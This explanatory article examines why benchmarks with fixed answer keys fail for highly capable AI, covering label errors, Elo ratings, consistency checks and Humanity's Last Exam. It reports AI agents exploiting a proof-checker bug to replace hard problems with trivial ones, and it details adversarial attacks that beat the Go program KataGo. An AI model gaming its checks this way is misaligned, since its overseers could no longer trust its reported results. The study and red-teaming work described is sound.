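# Why benchmarks with fixed answer keys break down for near-human and superhuman AI

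## How a supervised benchmark works and what it assumes

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard test that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks are supervised, meaning that people assemble a fixed set of tasks, decide the correct answer to each in advance, and score a system by how often it gives those answers. Researchers have compared programs this way since at least the 1990s. Most claims that one large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, trained on huge quantities of text) outperforms another are still based on such scores.

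Supervised benchmarks depend on people who know the answers. This mattered little while AI systems did much worse than the people writing the tests. In some fields, systems now match or beat specialists, and some researchers argue that fixed answer keys cannot measure such systems. The strength of that argument depends on what goes into a score.

### The parts of a benchmark

BoolQ is a collection of yes/no reading questions in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark released in 2019. In one example, the system receives a passage explaining that shower gel works perfectly well in place of shampoo, and must then answer whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel.

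The passage and the question together make up an *item*. The *answer key* holds one answer for each item. An *evaluator* compares the system's answer with the one in the key. A line of code can check a yes/no answer, but an essay may need a person or a second language model. The *score* is the share of items marked correct.

The stored answer to the shower gel question is TRUE (yes, it is bad), but the passage supports the opposite. A system that understands the passage and answers "no" is therefore marked wrong. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, list this item among the errors and ambiguities they found in such answer keys. Because a key can differ from the *ground truth*, the answer that is actually correct, scoring against it measures only agreement with the key.

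*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also lists a training set, from which systems learn before they face the test items, and a public leaderboard that ranks the results as parts of a benchmark. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate systems to predict how they will behave elsewhere, so a score matters mainly as a guide to performance on tasks that were not in the test. He writes the performance of a system π on an item μ as ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], the average of its response R over repeated tries. A benchmark score then averages ψ over the items.

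### What a score takes for granted

Getting from the score to that prediction requires at least four things.

Someone has to know the answers beforehand to write the answer key. The key also has to be right more often than the model. If the model is right more often, a mismatch between them is more likely to be the key's error than the model's.

The model must not have seen the items, and its developers must not have tuned it to them. The first problem is called *leakage* and the second *overfitting*, and either can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a case in which developers added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. Its scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, rose by more than 10 points, but its score on TriviaQA, which tests general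 knowledge in a different format, did not change. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes models that reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. Nobody knows exactly how, but they probably inferred the answers from the wording of the questions.

Finally, the items must still separate one system from another. Burden points out that two systems at 99% may differ a good deal in ability if the test has nothing hard enough to show it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this condition and the previous one into a single expression for how well an item discriminates:

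d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have optimised against it. The function φ peaks at zero. An item therefore distinguishes best between systems when θ equals c, and it doesn't distinguish between them at all if every system passes, every system fails, or z reaches 1. This is a modelling assumption that Esposito and Zhang did not fit to data, but it captures why a fixed test becomes less useful as c keeps rising and θ stays the same.

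### The argument that answer keys fail

The case against answer keys has three parts, and different people stress different ones.

A supervised benchmark assumes that the people who write its labels know the right answers. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that finds cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. Doctors wrote the answer key, so the system's score drops *because* it has improved. Some of those patients will develop a visible cancer a year later, and the labels could then be corrected if someone checked. Manheim worries more about treatment, since doctors would reject a better-than-expert recommendation and never find out what it would have done. Having a model write the benchmark instead doesn't obviously help. According to *Ask-E* (2026), such a benchmark can only test models weaker than the model that wrote it, and that model's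 answers may be wrong. Marking the strongest system would therefore require a stronger one.

A fixed answer key also can't cover new discoveries, because nobody knows the answer to an open question in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, predicts that comparison with human solutions will become impossible in that range, or at least too slow to keep up. It calls designing a practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

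Fixed benchmarks are also often criticised for leakage and overfitting. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that many popular tests are years old, so their items have probably found their way into training data. This problem does not depend on superhuman ability, since a weak model can memorise answers too, but more capable systems make it worse. *From AGI to ASI* warns that they can exhaust a fixed test quickly and then exploit bugs in the scoring.

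Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the argument its most exact form. They define a "post-comprehension regime", in which current ways of benchmarking no longer detect any significant improvement in the best language models. One or more of four conditions then hold:

- **A1.** People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier. A useful question has to defeat current models, have a definite answer, and cost a reasonable effort to write. Making questions longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than it adds real difficulty.
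- **A2.** Ground truth is unavailable. Even if a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot practically verify it.
- **A3.** People cannot judge an answer as a whole.
- **A4.** Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because telling a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one requires nearly solving it.

If A2 failed, there would be nothing to grade answers against. This is more serious than A4 failing on its own, which would be a minor problem because a test with checkable answers can rank systems well without anyone labelling its questions easy or hard.

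Marro and colleagues believe that the shift has already begun, but this is contested. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, introducing *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, grants that benchmarks now face a crisis but sets out to explain why they have worked despite long-standing complaints about them. The disagreement is partly about money. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a good item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, which would make frontier tests expensive long before they became impossible. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also describe a gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. Board games, expert exams, research mathematics, software repair and forecasting strain these conditions in different ways, and they provide the evidence for settling the disagreement.

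### What an imperfect key does to a score

Arithmetically, an answer key can remain useful within limits after a model becomes more accurate than the key, though the claim about labellers may seem to suggest otherwise.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, as in BoolQ. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, measured against the ground truth, and let *k* be the accuracy of the key. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the key's, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the key is right or wrong.

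The model earns a mark whenever it agrees with the key. That can happen because both are right, with probability *ak*. It can also happen because both are wrong: with only two answers on offer, two wrong answers must be the same answer. The probability of that is (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*). Adding the two gives

expected score = *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)

If the key is right 90% of the time, a model that is also right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A perfect model scores 90%, losing ten points to errors in the key. A model that has learned to copy the labeller, mistakes included, breaks the independence assumption. It scores 100%, ten points more than the perfect model, although it is right only 90% of the time.

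The formula can be rearranged as (1 − *k*) + (2*k* − 1)*a*. With *k* = 0.9 that is 0.1 + 0.8*a*, so ten points of real improvement show up as eight points on the test. If the key is right more than half the time and the errors are independent, a better model gets a better expected score, even when it is already more accurate than the key. A rather poor key can therefore still rank models. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, includes a consistent result that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect only one noisy label per item.

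When a model is more accurate than the answer key, most of the marks it loses are due to errors in the key. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *k* is the key's, the model loses a mark when it is wrong and the key is right, with probability (1 − *a*)*k*, or when it is right and the key is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *k*). The two probabilities are equal when *a* = *k*, and the second is larger when *a* is greater than *k*. A model that is right 98% of the time, graded against a key that is right 90% of the time, loses 11.6% of the marks, and about five in six of those losses are errors in the key. An engineer who studied those failures to improve the system would mostly be studying errors in the key.

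Independence carries a lot of weight here, and there is good reason to doubt it. People mislabel confusing items, and models that learn from human labels can pick up the same confusions. So drop the assumption, and let *w* be the model's accuracy on just those items where the key is wrong. On all other items the score and the truth coincide, which leaves

score − true accuracy = (1 − *k*)(1 − 2*w*)

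The score is too high for a model that correctly answers fewer than half of the items whose answer key is wrong, and too low for a model that correctly answers more than half. The benchmark can therefore rank two models in the wrong order if one shares the labellers' errors and the other does not.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item sent for review. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the errors were systematic, such as labelling one animal as a similar one. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled items,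 larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and scored worse against the corrected labels. If such items had been only 6% more prevalent, the small network ResNet-18 would have outranked the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

### Better than which people?

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a model is called "superhuman" when it beats the average human accuracy on a set of questions, which is often a weaker claim than the word suggests. Declerck and colleagues examined who the humans in such comparisons were. The best systems beat the human baseline on 6 of SuperGLUE's 10 tasks, but that baseline came largely from crowdworkers, who were paid an average of $3.60 an hour for one reading task. For BoolQ, human accuracy was measured on 100 questions, about 3% of the test. In chess, by contrast, IBM's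 Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion.

An answer key can be much more accurate than any one person who contributed to it. Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time, independently label every yes/no item, and the key records the majority answer. The key will be right about 94% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy is ten points more accurate than each annotator but still less accurate than the key.

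GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, allows a similar inference. Specialists average about 70% on it, while *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports 85–88% for leading models. If the key were only as accurate as the average specialist, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 70%. Either the key is much more accurate than that, or the models reproduce its errors. The first is quite possible, since a question's writer can spend far longer on it than a specialist seeing it for the first time.

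The benchmark becomes unreliable only when a model outperforms the best people available to write and check the answers, when those people have whatever time and references they can get. For the argument about labellers to hold, "superhuman" must mean better than these people, which is a much higher standard than beating the average annotator. "Near-human" means about as good as them.

### Checking an answer and finding one

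Even at that level, the argument holds only if marking an answer takes as much skill as producing it, and marking often takes less.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a child can check a finished one by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed numbers are unchanged. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A program can check every step of a formal proof written in a computer-readable language such as Lean, whether a student or a superhuman system wrote it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that finding a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking means looking at a single candidate.

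Factoring also shows that the person who sets a question need not be able to solve it. A setter can multiply two large primes in private, publish the product, and ask for the factors. The setter then knows the answer to a problem that may be far too hard for them to solve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) recommends designing tests the same way, by starting from a solution and constructing the problem around it. Marro and colleagues reply that generated questions work only in domains with formal specifications and scale poorly to open-ended reasoning. That seems right, and it limits the method's use because most people want to know more about an AI system than whether it can factor numbers.

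They also see limits to formal proof. Many tasks are hard to formalise, and a proof may establish a statement that differs from what people meant to ask. They add that if an AI system writes proofs too long for people to read, people end up trusting the system under test. This last point is the weakest of the three, because people need to trust only the checking program and the statement of the theorem, and neither has to come from the system. The checker does have to work, though. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which AI agents, set to prove mathematical conjectures, found a bug in an automated proof checker that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the method soon spread among them.

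When nobody can check a whole answer, someone may still be able to check part of it. A person who could never certify a 50-page proof can often confirm that a particular step fails once a critic has pointed to it. Marro and colleagues had eight models answer mathematics questions and criticise one another's answers. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the worst model to 99% for the best, but the models' critiques agreed with a reference verdict between 88% and 96% of the time. The reference verdicts came from a language model, so these figures don't show how often the critiques were correct. This kind of check can also only prove answers wrong, because an answer with no confirmed error may still contain one that nobody has found.

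Checking a model's answers for consistency is another partial test. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, evaluators can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without knowing which.

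Many tasks can be graded only by judgment, such as deciding whether a treatment plan is the best available or whether a business strategy is sound. *Rubric Curriculum RL* observes that picking answers by such a judgment raises their expected quality but cannot guarantee that any of them is correct. The circularity argument applies fully to these tasks and hardly at all to sudoku. It applies only partly to chess. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game, but Fluri and colleagues point out that no human can settle whether a particular move by a superhuman program was the right one.

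## Chess and Go, where play beyond the human level can be measured

Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure progress in chess programs. Mac Hack VI, one of the better programs of the time, plays decently but can't compete with grandmasters. The obvious test is to ask grandmasters for the best move in a set of positions and count how often a program picks it. This works for decades, because the programs that match the grandmasters' choices most often also win the most games. It stops working in the late 1990s, when grandmasters' moves are no longer always the ones that win and a program loses a mark for finding a better one. A decade later every chess engine is stronger than any human, and the test is meaningless.

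Chess programmers avoid this problem by having their programs play one another. The rules determine who won, even if no human understands the moves. Nobody has to write down the right moves beforehand, so the test still works when the programs play better than any possible labeller or find moves nobody has thought of. There is also little test data to leak, since most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. Overfitting is still possible, as researchers later found in Go.

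Matches between programs also reveal differences that people can't see. A grandmaster who loses every game to a program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly better. Manheim points out that such matches show programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

### From results to ratings

Chess players summarise results with Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised them. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the formula predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

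expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a 400-point lead raises it to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player with a 400-point lead therefore loses ten times as many points for a defeat as they gain for a win.

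The Elo formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength *s* and sets the probability that player *i* beats player *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Substituting 10^(rating/400) for each strength gives the Elo formula, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a 10-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favorite over C, the model predicts that A is a 100-to-1 favorite over C.

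A rating scale can extend past the human level even if no person can beat the best program, as long as there is a series of increasingly strong programs, each of which sometimes beats the next. The scale also has no maximum, unlike many other measures. Manheim gives the example of counting accidents to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Because the cars keep to the speed limit, the count can't show whether they would also be safe at much higher speeds.

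A rating measures strength only relative to a pool of opponents. Predicted results depend on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them. Sometimes the pool is just a program and its earlier version. Stockfish's developers described version 6 of their leading chess program as 50 points stronger than version 5 "in self play", which means an expected score of 57% against its predecessor. *KataGo V1.3*, on the strongest Go program that anyone can download, reported a gain of about 100 points "at least in self-play testing". A new version can learn to beat the old one without improving as much against other opponents. Researchers now also calculate ratings for language models, from human votes on their answers or from questions that models write for one another, but the winners of those contests are not determined by the rules of a game.

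### How many stones ahead?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them completely. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the games even measures the gap in skill between the two players.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points of territory. He lost the first and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two because he thought three would give him the advantage, and because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an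 even game".

Three games are a small sample, since a player who wins only 30% of such games has a 22% chance of winning at least two out of three. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The time limits also favoured him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The human level used for comparison also keeps changing. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent the past ten years learning from AI.

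### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies.

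The first adversary won through a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a territory doesn't count if it contains even a few enemy stones, including stones that are certain to be captured. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on the count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, although its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo modified not to pass early.

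They then trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one won through its play on the board. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

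The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's. But most amateurs can beat the adversary, even though they lose to KataGo. A single rating per player cannot describe this rock-paper-scissors cycle. The cycle was somewhat surprising, since earlier research had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players become more skilled.

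A person can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to a report carried by the American Go Association. He studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gives his record as 14 wins in 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Shin, a far better player, needed to receive two himself, although he faced a later version of KataGo and played ordinary Go.

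### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, the first of which was to train KataGo on positions from earlier attacks. A retrained adversary still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and in 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's developer added the new positions to its training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The team also found a different attack, which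 gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where it can't legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence did make attacks harder, at least for an attacker with little computing power.

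The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. That might have explained why it misjudged rings that stretch across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but an adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn to handle such rings.

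*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a network that combines the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. Recorded games are a fixed attack, however, and Tseng and colleagues found those easy to defend against. Resisting an attacker who adapts is harder. KataGo has since adopted transformers too, and AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But greater strength in ordinary games has been a poor guide to whether a program has this weakness.

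Matches can still measure strength. Every one of KataGo's losses was scored correctly, and the problem was the choice of opponents. KataGo's rating came from games against copies of itself, similar programs and people playing normally, and it was accurate for opponents of that kind. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

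"Superhuman" in Go therefore means better than any human who plays in the ordinary way, though a human may still be able to win. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which none of the programs they defended met. They call a program *human robust* if nobody can induce it to make a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

A match can show that one program is stronger than another, but not which moves were mistakes. Fluri and colleagues look for mistakes with consistency checks like the one on Argentina's World Cup chances. In these checks, if inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … satisfy a relation P, their correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. When the model's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong.

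In the simplest case, two inputs must have the same correct answer *y*, and the model answers *f*₁ and *f*₂. However large *y* is,

|*f*₁ − *y*| + |*f*₂ − *y*| ≥ |*f*₁ − *f*₂|

so at least one answer is off by half the gap or more. The evaluator can work out this minimum error without knowing *y*.

Their first test was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They checked four rules:

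| What changes | Why the score should stay the same | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns or castling | Direction matters only to pawns and castling | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | The score already assumes best play | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player had no choice | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | The position is equivalent | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

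The first row covers 200,000 artificial positions, and the others cover 400,000 positions from a database of games. A gap of 0.05 may not matter, since it need not change which move the program plays. The large gaps are serious errors, but very rare. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of its winning chances by as much as 69%. In a position from a master-level game, the program recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

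Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those that produced the biggest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, an average over ordinary positions reveals little about the failures a determined opponent could find. Stockfish, which searches differently, was also mostly consistent but failed some checks of every type.

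The same method works on questions about the future, whose answers nobody can check yet. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models current in 2023. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
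| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts follow a known trend, e.g. the 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row, for Bayes' rule, looks worse than it is because its threshold is stricter. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while for the other two probability rules the gap has to exceed 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

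The third task was legal judgment, where even experts disagree about the right answer. One model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but when the researchers reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail with the original record but granted it with the worse one. A lawyer can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without deciding who deserved bail.

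### Consistent and wrong

Correct answers can't contradict one another, so consistency is necessary for correctness, but it isn't sufficient. A chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the negation, rewording and Bayes checks, but its forecasts would be useless. In the inequality above, *f*₁ and *f*₂ can be equal and both very far from *y*.

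Training a model to be consistent doesn't obviously help either. As a rough substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on these pairs, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The experiment was small, but it suggests that developers could overfit a model to a set of consistency checks, much as they can to an answer key.

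The relation between consistency and accuracy is easiest to study on questions with known answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an experiment that found little or no correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to reworded questions. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) automates the checks and applies them to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model names the concept behind a question and is then tested on that concept. This method scales well, but part of each test comes from the model being tested.

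Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors such checks would miss. They gave models from two leading families finance questions with known answers, and varied the questions in ten ways. An evaluator who investigated only answers with a consistency below 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have missed 60% of the wrong answers. The pattern held even when the researchers counted only perfectly consistent answers, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

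## Humanity's Last Exam and the errors in expert answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the strongest language models of the time. One question is about how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. No rule settles that the way the rules of chess settle who won a game, so the exam depends on experts for its answers. A worrying share of those answers turned out to be wrong or disputed while models were still failing most of the exam.

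### Building the exam

By late 2024, leading models scored above 90% on the MMLU benchmark, which left little room to tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, recruited experts to write a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The questions cover over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer, such as a number. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and optional co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

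Contributors first had to try their questions on leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a private test set to detect overfitting.

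The reviewers mostly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the two organisers and the exam's contributors explain that many questions were so specialised that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

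### Scores in 2025

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | January 2025 | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | January 2025 | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% |

The o3-mini score comes from Phan and colleagues, and the others appear in the 2026 paper. Newer models have since replaced all of the models scored here. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 scored about half that in August.

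The organisers screened out questions that models such as GPT-4o and o1 answered correctly. These models still scored above zero because their answers vary, and a model that fails a question once may get it right on the next try. This makes o1's 8.0% a poor measure of its ability. The rise to 25.3% compares a model that the organisers screened against with one that they didn't, although Claude 4 Sonnet, which also wasn't part of the screening, scored only 7.8%. The last three models in the table also came out after the organisers had published the questions, so leakage may have helped them.

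Models also had to state their confidence in each answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 83 percentage points for o1 and 50 for GPT-5. Most of this gap is probably real overconfidence, but errors in the answer key make it look larger, because a confident correct answer counts as a confident mistake when the key is wrong.

### How many of the answers are wrong?

In mid-2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the method, which combined an agent that searches the scientific literature with independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

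The exam's makers did their own check by having students from top American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They discussed each apparent error with the question's author until everyone agreed, used the results to fix or remove similar questions, and then repeated the exercise with another 200. Their final estimate is that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

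A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18% of them faulty. That rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when the benchmark's makers counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object for a question to count as faulty.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives three reasons for not trusting a single reviewer's objection to an answer. The reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that confirms the answer. Some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, so the literature may not contain them. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which need not be proven. The first and third reasons are fair. The second is less reassuring, because if outsiders can't check an answer, the key depends on one person's word.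 Contributors also helped decide whether their own answers were wrong, which probably lowered the benchmark makers' estimate of the error rate.

Humanity's Last Exam describes its disagreement rate as typical of well-known benchmarks. That rate is well above the average error rate of at least 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues found in older test sets, although the two studies used different methods.

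If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. The errors also make lower scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 25.3%. If it matched none of the wrong keys, its true accuracy could be as low as 25.3%, if it got all of those questions wrong, or as high as 40.7%, if it got them all right.

FutureHouse has released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The exam's makers have announced HLE-Rolling, which they will keep correcting and extending so that researchers can switch to it once models approach the limit that errors in the original place on scores.

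These errors arose without a superhuman model. The best models were failing more than 85% of the exam when it came out, and many people could have checked the answers given enough time. Checking thousands of specialised questions properly is expensive, and the exam's makers chose to do most of it after release.

### Why the screen collects errors

Careless review only partly explains the errors in the answer key. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, so screening for questions that models fail keeps both kinds.

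Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. Models match 80% of the correct keys but only 5% of the wrong ones, since they would have to make the same mistake as the writer. A screen that removes every question on which the models match the key leaves 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys and, on average, 47.5 of the 50 with wrong ones. The screen has therefore raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 47.5/237.5, or 20%.

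If the models are better and match 95% of the correct keys, only 47.5 questions with correct keys remain, alongside the same 47.5 with wrong keys. Half of the exam's answer keys are then wrong.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds. If models match a share *g* of the good keys and a share *b* of the bad ones, then

odds that a surviving key is wrong = odds before the screen × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *g*)

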